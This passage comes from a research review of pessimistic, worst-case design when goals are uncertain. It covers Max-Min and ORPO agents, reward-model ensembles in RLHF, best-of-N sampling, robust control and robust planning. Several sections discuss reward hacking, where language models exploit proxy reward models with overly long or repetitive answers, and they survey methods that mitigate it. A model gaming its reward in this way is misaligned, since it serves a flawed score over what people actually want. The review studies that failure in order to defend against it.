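The smaller set also made the worst case more informative. With the opponent limited to the proxy's features, the linear agent's worst-case return was 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. Both are above zero, so the agent would beat the reference policy under any allowed weights. The ordinary Max-Min agent scored −0.06 and −1.11 on the same test, and ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41.

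The guarantee fails when the features are wrong. The true traffic reward depends on commuting time instead of speed, and the true pandemic reward includes political cost. When the opponent could use these features, the linear agent's worst case fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic task. Ordinary Max-Min's worst case was slightly better in traffic, at −0.06, but still much worse in the pandemic task. When the opponent could again choose any correlated reward, the linear agent's worst case was −11,900 in traffic and −682,000 in the pandemic task.

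The opponent's choice of weights can also help a designer find what is missing from a proxy. Against the ORPO agent in the pandemic task, the opponent put a large weight on political cost, because that agent's lockdowns were politically costly. It put no weight on political cost against the Max-Min agent, which incurred none. However, somebody has to think of political cost before the opponent can use it. In the glucose task, the researchers didn't try the linear method because, without medical knowledge, they couldn't tell which of the simulator's many health measures mattered.

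### Reward models for language models

Developers often ask people to compare a language model's answers, fit a reward model to their choices, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the usual failures as repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people judge poorly.

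In an early attempt at pessimism, Thomas Coste and colleagues studied ensembles of reward models in 2023, including a rule that gives each answer the lowest score from any model. If five models score an answer 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the rule gives it 3 instead of the average of 7, so training reinforces that answer less. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If all five models overrate long answers by 4 points, the lowest score is also 4 points too high.

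Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the average and the lowest score are the two limits of Hansen and Sargent's formula, in which an opponent is penalized for shifting probability toward the worst possibilities. If $\beta$ is the size of the penalty, the adjusted score for the five scores above is 6.78 when $\beta=10$, 4.58 when $\beta=1$ and 3.16 when $\beta=0.1$. For large $\beta$, the adjusted score is close to the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, a third common way to combine an ensemble. They also give an optimistic version with the signs reversed, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether to be pessimistic.

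The formula can't correct a mistake that all the reward models share, because it uses only the spread of their scores. Other methods try to catch such mistakes by measuring how unusual an answer is. The penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) amounts to preparing for the worst error in the weights that a reward model gives to an answer's features. It is small for features that vary a lot among the original model's answers, and large for an answer that stands out in a direction where those answers hardly vary. This method would mark down such an answer even if five reward models agreed about it and were all wrong.

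Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned the reward model itself to be pessimistic, then let the language model maximize the reward model's score with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. On a standard summarization dataset, the resulting model moved far from that behaviour and still performed well. This suggests that keeping a model close to its original behaviour isn't the only way to avoid reward hacking. A penalty for distance can also rule out good policies simply because they differ from the original behaviour.

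Pessimism can also be applied after training. A common method, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in 1,000 wrongly gets the reward model's top score, the chance of generating at least one such answer rises from about 1% when N is 10 to almost 100% when N is 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical point. It proposes a sampling method that limits the chi-squared divergence from the original model, as ORPO does during training. This method achieves the best possible regret in the paper's framework, given how often the original model produces good answers and how accurate the reward model is.

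Outside language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a method that reduces a reward when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators do. In grid worlds, this reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and performance stayed competitive when the reward was right. The annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that rewards are most wrong where disagreement is greatest, which fails when the estimates or the annotators share a mistake.

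The measured gains in answer quality are small compared with the losses these methods prevent. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, training on the proxy alone lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, but the difference between the two penalties is within the variation between runs. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, ORPO gained 0.54 over the reference policy, and an average of five reward models gained 0.15. Max-Min, which prepares for the worst correlated reward, gained 0.35, about a third less than ORPO. In both studies the "true" score came from a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough training could exploit theirs too.

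### How large the uncertainty set should be

The best evidence about the size of the set comes from the values of $r$ that Liu and colleagues tried. A lower $r$ lets the opponent choose rewards that have less in common with the proxy. These are Max-Min's true returns for some of those values:

| $r$ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
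| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

Max-Min beat the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 combinations of task and $r$. It did so at $r$ values of 0.3 and 0.4 in traffic, from 0.2 to 0.6 in the tomato task, and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the other two tasks. No single value worked in all four tasks. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 runs, though the researchers varied its penalty over a much narrower range.

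The losses at high $r$ in traffic and the tomato task are expected from an agent that relies too much on a bad proxy. The losses at $r=0.1$ are more surprising, because a very cautious agent should at least match the reference policy. Even if the true correlation is higher than the assumed one, a policy with a worst case of zero or better should do no worse than the reference policy, provided its proxy score is no lower. So the training itself must have failed. A likely reason is that the penalty counts ten times as much as the proxy at $r=0.1$, so errors in estimating the penalty can easily outweigh the proxy. The largest uncertainty set gives the safest policy in theory, but it never performed best in these tests.

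The sets that worked allowed large errors in the reward for behaviour that was rare under the reference policy, but kept the reward tied to the proxy for ordinary behaviour. Where the designer knew most of the relevant features, limiting the opponent to those features worked better still. The right value of $r$ depends on how good the proxy is, which a designer can estimate by getting the true reward for a sample of ordinary cases. With 100 independent cases and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end for more caution. They also propose, but haven't tested, minimizing the largest regret across all values of $r$, so that the agent doesn't lose too much if the proxy is better than expected.

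## The record of robust control and robust planning

Engineers and planners chose uncertainty sets for working systems decades before anyone trained a neural network against an adversarial reward. They have the longest practical experience of worst-case design, but almost all of it involves uncertainty about facts rather than goals.

### Optimal control without a safety margin

A controller is a policy that turns measurements of a physical system, such as an aircraft, into commands, often many times a second. Around 1960, engineers learned to calculate the controller that minimizes the sum of squared errors and squared control effort for a linear system. Rawlings and Mannini (2025) trace this method, the linear quadratic regulator, to Richard Bellman's work in 1957 and Rudolf Kalman's in 1960.

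The regulator has guaranteed safety margins if it can measure the system's whole state. Bernhardsson and Åström give the standard margins in *Control System Design*. The system stays stable if its actuators (the motors or valves that carry out commands) are at least half as strong as the designer assumed, with no upper limit. It also tolerates a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle.

In most systems, engineers can't measure the full state, so they add a Kalman filter, which estimates it from noisy measurements. The combination, called LQG control, has the lowest possible average cost if the model is right and the noise is normally distributed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG control has no guaranteed safety margins.

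He proved this with a system that has two state variables and one measurement. The design has two settings, the weight on errors and the strength of the random disturbances. With both at 1, the system is stable only if the actuator has between 92% and 106% of its assumed strength. With both at 100, an actuator 0.7% too strong makes the system unstable. If both state variables are measured, the same regulator with both settings at 1 is stable at any actuator strength above 47% of the assumed value. The filter causes the instability because it predicts the system's motion from the commands, so when the actuator is stronger than modeled, the regulator acts on wrong predictions.

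This happens because LQG treats the actuator's strength as certain, not because it averages over the noise. If the designer had given even a small probability to a strength that makes the system unstable, the average loss would have grown without limit over a long run, and a Bayesian would have rejected the design too.

Doyle himself suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. If the designer pretends that noise at the actuator has a million times the variance of the measurement noise, the first design becomes stable for any strength between 52% and 605% of the assumed value. This remedy changes the designer's probabilities without introducing an opponent. LQG also had a good record where its assumptions held. Bernhardsson and Åström note its use in the space program and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

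### H-infinity control as a game

H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in the early 1980s, replaces random noise with an opponent. The opponent chooses the disturbances $w_t$ that push the system around, and its only limit is their total energy, the sum of their squares. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* describes the controller as the leader in a zero-sum game and the disturbance as the follower, the same order of play as in maximin. For a system that starts at rest, with state $x_t$ and command $u_t$, the controller solves

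$$\gamma_*^2=\min_{\text{controller}}\ \max_{w}\ \frac{\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t+u_t^\top R u_t\right)}{\sum_t \lVert w_t\rVert^2}$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the weights on errors and effort. The result $\gamma_*^2$ is the largest weighted total of errors and effort that a unit of disturbance energy can cause.

For a small example, take a cart whose distance from its target changes by $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, with a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2$ at each step. This table gives the cost per unit of disturbance energy over a long run:

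| Controller | Steady push | Random pushes | Alternating pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost: $u=-0.62x$ | 3.62 | 1.62 | 0.72 |
| H-infinity: $u=-x$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compromise: $u=-0.88x$ | 2.29 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Expects the last push to repeat | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Knows all future pushes | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The H-infinity controller corrects the whole error at every step, so the cart is always off target by the last push, and the cost is 2 whatever the opponent does. The average-cost controller corrects 62% of the error. Its cost is 19% lower than the H-infinity controller's when the pushes are random, but 81% higher when they all go the same way.

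Pessimism makes the controller more active here, whereas in the four-option table it led the agent to do nothing. In an even clearer case from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the average-cost controller does nothing and the H-infinity controller acts.

Designing against an imagined disturbance also protects against errors in the model. A push that always equals half the cart's current error has the same effect as an error that grows by 50% per step when left alone. The average-cost controller keeps the cart stable if this growth is below 62%, and the H-infinity controller if it is below 100%. An engineer who doubts the model can therefore design against a hostile disturbance without believing one exists.

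### What the caution costs

Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of $\mathcal{H}_{\infty}$ Control*, compared this cautious approach with a controller that knows every future disturbance. They proved a bound on the H-infinity controller's regret that grows with the gap between the actual disturbances and the worst case it prepares for. They also studied a controller that treats a forecast of the disturbances as certain. Its regret bound has a similar form but is lower for an error of the same size. By this measure, H-infinity control behaves much like a controller that always forecasts the worst case. Comparing upper bounds can't prove that one method does better, but Karapetyan and colleagues also cite simulations in which algorithms that learn as they go outperformed H-infinity control.

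Each movement of the cart reveals the last push, so a controller can learn from it by assuming that the next push will be the same. This lowers the cost from 2 under H-infinity control to 1 if the push is steady, but raises it to 13 if the pushes alternate. Real adaptive controllers have failed too. In 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams, partly because its adaptive control system didn't reduce its response while the plane was oscillating.

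Control engineers have also developed a version of minimax regret. In *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020), the controller minimizes the largest gap between its cost and a benchmark controller's, per unit of disturbance energy. *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) uses the ratio of the two costs instead and shows that this is a regret problem with different weights. If the cart's benchmark controller knows all future pushes, the largest regret is 2.62 for the average-cost controller and 1.8 for the H-infinity controller. Among controllers that always correct a fixed share of the error, the best corrects 88% of it and has a largest regret of about 1.48.

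### Allowing only errors that can happen

An opponent limited only by the size of its errors may cause faults that the machine can't have. Suppose parts A and B of a machine can each distort their own signals by a fraction $\varepsilon$. A distortion in B is ten times larger when it reaches A, and a distortion in A is ten times smaller when it reaches B. A full trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by $10\times 0.1\times\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2$, so disturbances can't build up until $\varepsilon$ reaches 1. But an opponent limited only by size can also add a connection that the machine doesn't have, so that A's signal drives B's distortion directly. The trip then multiplies a disturbance by $10\varepsilon$, and the machine looks unsafe once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1.

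In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, which measures how large errors must be to cause instability when each is confined to its own part of the machine. Engineers using it can often allow much larger errors without making the controller more cautious.

Sigurd Skogestad, Manfred Morari and Doyle applied this idea in 1988 to a model of a high-purity distillation column, which separates two liquids. The controller adjusts two flows, and each adjustment can be up to 20% larger or smaller than commanded. A controller that exactly inverts the model works perfectly if the model is exact. But if one flow responds 20% too strongly and the other 20% too weakly, a requested change in one product overshoots to almost six times its intended size, and the other product, which should stay the same, moves by more than six times the size of the requested change. On their scale, a score of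 1 or less means the column meets its requirements under every permitted error. The inverting controller scored 5.8, and the controller they designed for structured errors scored about 1.

The improvement is large, but it comes from a model, and the inverting controller is easy to beat. A designer who averaged over the possible flow errors would also have rejected that controller. Listing the flow errors and giving them realistic limits helped most.

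Even careful worst-case design protects only against the errors the designer lists. In 1997 Lee Keel and Shankar Bhattacharyya showed that H-infinity and structured designs, which allowed for errors in the machine but not in the controller, can produce controllers that become unstable when their own coefficients change very slightly. Designs that optimize average performance can have the same flaw.

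### How many things go wrong at once

In a typical planning problem, a company maximizes profit subject to limits such as the capacity of a truck. Small errors in the data can ruin a plan that looks optimal, because such a plan often reaches every limit exactly. In 2000, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski tested 90 standard problems. In 13 of them, errors of 0.01% in the data could make the optimal plan break a limit by 50% or more. Plans that guarded against such errors lost almost no value.

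When the errors are larger, guarding against all of them costs more. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed planning as though every uncertain number took its worst value at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), gave the opponent a budget instead. Suppose that item $j$ weighs $\bar a_j$ but could weigh up to $\hat a_j$ more, that $x_j$ is 1 if the planner packs it and 0 if not, and that the capacity is $b$. If at most $\Gamma$ items can be heavier than expected, the plan has to satisfy

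$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j x_j\le b$$

The opponent picks the set $S$ of items after seeing the plan. With $\Gamma=0$ the planner trusts the data, and with $\Gamma$ equal to the number of items the method is Soyster's.

Their example has 200 items to choose from and a capacity of 4,000. Each item weighs between 20 and 29 units, give or take 10%:

| Budget $\Gamma$ | Chance of exceeding the capacity, at most | Value of the plan | Value lost |
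|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | 0 |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.6% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.1% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.5% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.4% |
| 200 (Soyster) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A planner who accepts a 0.57% risk gives up 1.5% of the value instead of 5.5%. (A fractional budget lets the opponent raise one more item's weight by part of its limit.)

The probabilities in the second column assume that the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. The method therefore uses an opponent to meet a target stated as a probability. The calculation fails if the errors have a common cause. If one faulty scale weighed every item, for example, all the weights might be wrong by the same percentage, equally likely to be anything from −10% to 10%. The plan with a budget of 36.8 would then exceed the capacity more than a third of the time.

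Errors in goals often have common causes too, as when several reward models all overrate long answers.

### Errors that the data could not reveal

Hansen and Sargent's formula did not specify the size of the opponent's penalty. They later proposed setting it by checking whether one could distinguish the opponent's model from the reference model using the available data. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) uses this test to keep the amount of caution empirically plausible.

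In the test, a hypothetical statistician must decide which of the two models produced the data. She can err by picking the opponent's model when the reference model is true, or the reverse. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* defines the overall detection error probability as the average of the probabilities of these two errors. It is 50% if she can't tell the models apart at all from the data, and close to zero if the difference is obvious. The modeler picks a threshold, often 10% or 20%, and makes the penalty just large enough to keep the worst-case model's error probability at or above it.

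Suppose an economy's quarterly growth varies with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the opponent lowers average growth by $\delta$ points. With $T$ quarters of data, the error probability is $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{T}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. At a threshold of 10%, the opponent can lower average growth by 0.18 points a quarter if there are 200 quarters of data, and by 0.36 points if there are 50.

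This method is better than choosing the penalty by feel, because it gives the opponent less freedom as evidence accumulates. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, by Hansen, Sargent and Wang, uses the test to constrain the single number that represents a household's preference for robustness.

But passing the test doesn't make a model likely. A disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance each quarter would be absent from 200 quarters of data 82% of the time. If the reference model treats the disaster as practically impossible, the error probability is about 41%, far above the threshold, so the opponent may add the disaster even if no one has a reason to expect it.

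The test also applies to goals. If the signal indicates the true goal 75% of the time and the threshold is 10%, the designer should let the opponent choose either goal until the agent has seen seven signals, when the error probability falls to 7%. But if two reward functions agree about everything the agent can observe, the error probability stays at 50% however much data arrives, so the test never limits the opponent's choice between them.

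### How wrong an estimate can be

Ben-Haim's method from the gold-coin example belongs to info-gap decision theory, which conservation biologists have applied to problems such as protecting the Sumatran rhino. Let $\tilde u$ be the best estimate of some unknown quantities and $r_c$ the minimum acceptable reward. The method picks the option $q$ with the highest robustness,

$$\hat\alpha(q)=\max\{\alpha:\ R(q,u)\ge r_c\ \text{ for every } u \text{ within } \alpha \text{ of } \tilde u\}$$

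Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that this number is not very informative when the estimate may be far off. In his example, an investor splits one unit of money between two assets. She estimates that a unit of the first will be worth 16 and a unit of the second 14, and she needs at least 10. The most robust split puts 60% in the first asset. It meets the minimum as long as the true pair of values lies within 7.2 of the estimated pair. If she had estimated 20 for both, she would have split the money equally and found a robustness of 14.1. Sniedovich asks why she should prefer one answer to the other when she has little confidence in either estimate.

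He also proves that the result doesn't depend on the size of the full range of possible values, once that range extends a little beyond the errors the best option can withstand. The method would give the same robustness whether the true values could lie within 10 of the estimate or within 10,000. A second theorem shows that info-gap is a form of maximin in which the opponent can choose only values near the estimate.

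Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, answers that maximin and info-gap address different questions. Maximin finds how bad the worst case is, which helps only if someone can bound the possible cases. Info-gap measures how wrong a model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which makes sense even if nobody can bound the error. He adds that if the robustness is small, the analyst should be confident only about cases close to the model. He also argues that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities.

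In the investment example, Ben-Haim's last claim holds if the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same standard deviation. He and Sniedovich would probably both accept that condition. Putting 60% in the first asset then gives the best chance of reaching 10, however large the errors are. That chance is 93% if the standard deviation is 5, but 64% if it is 20. In the second case the choice is still right, but it is not very robust.

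The choice changes if the errors aren't centred on zero. If the first estimate is typically 6 too high, the investor should put everything in the second asset. The choice also depends on the relative size of the errors. If the second estimate is twice as uncertain as the first, the most robust split puts 86% in the first asset. So someone who uses the method needs to know something about the errors. In a related criticism from 2013, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), Keith Hayes and colleagues asked people who apply the method to explain why it should give useful answers in their particular case.

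For an agent with an uncertain goal, the proxy reward serves as the estimate. Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest-scoring plan's proxy reward tends to be too high. A designer who computes how much error that plan can withstand should therefore compare the result with the error she expects in highest-scoring plans, not with the proxy's typical error.

### Applying this record to goals

Robust control evaluates every disturbance with the same cost function, so engineers don't have to put different goals on a common scale to find the worst case. Engineers do have doubts about their objectives, but they seldom handle them by imagining an adversary who chooses the worst-case objective. Karapetyan and colleagues call the weights $Q$ and $R$ design matrices, and in practice engineers often adjust such weights, run the system and repeat until they like how it behaves. This works when someone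 can judge the result, so it is a good model for a program whose user can see what it did and complain, but a poor one for a plan whose effects nobody can evaluate in time.

Engineers can also measure how wrong their models are. They can command a valve a thousand times and record how far it ends up from the commanded position, so a limit such as 20% can come from evidence. A designer can check a proxy reward on ordinary cases in the same way, but she has to guess how fast the errors grow as plans become stranger.

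Finally, everyone involved agrees that an unstable aircraft is a catastrophe. Likewise, deleting all of a user's files is terrible under nearly any goal she might have. If an outcome is a disaster under every candidate goal, it is also a disaster under an average of them, so the agent doesn't need to imagine an opponent choosing its goal. The agent still has to work out whether a given plan would delete the files, but that is a question of fact, so the methods of robust control apply directly. Such an opponent makes a difference only when an outcome is a disaster under some candidate goals but not others, and engineers have little experience with that case.

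The published record probably makes worst-case design look better than it is. Engineers write papers about robust controllers that worked, often comparing them with a design that ignored the errors they were built to handle. A company that finds its robust controller too sluggish will usually retune it and publish nothing. Planners who decide that protection costs too much don't report it either. Nobody counts these cases, so the share of attempts that succeeded is unknown.
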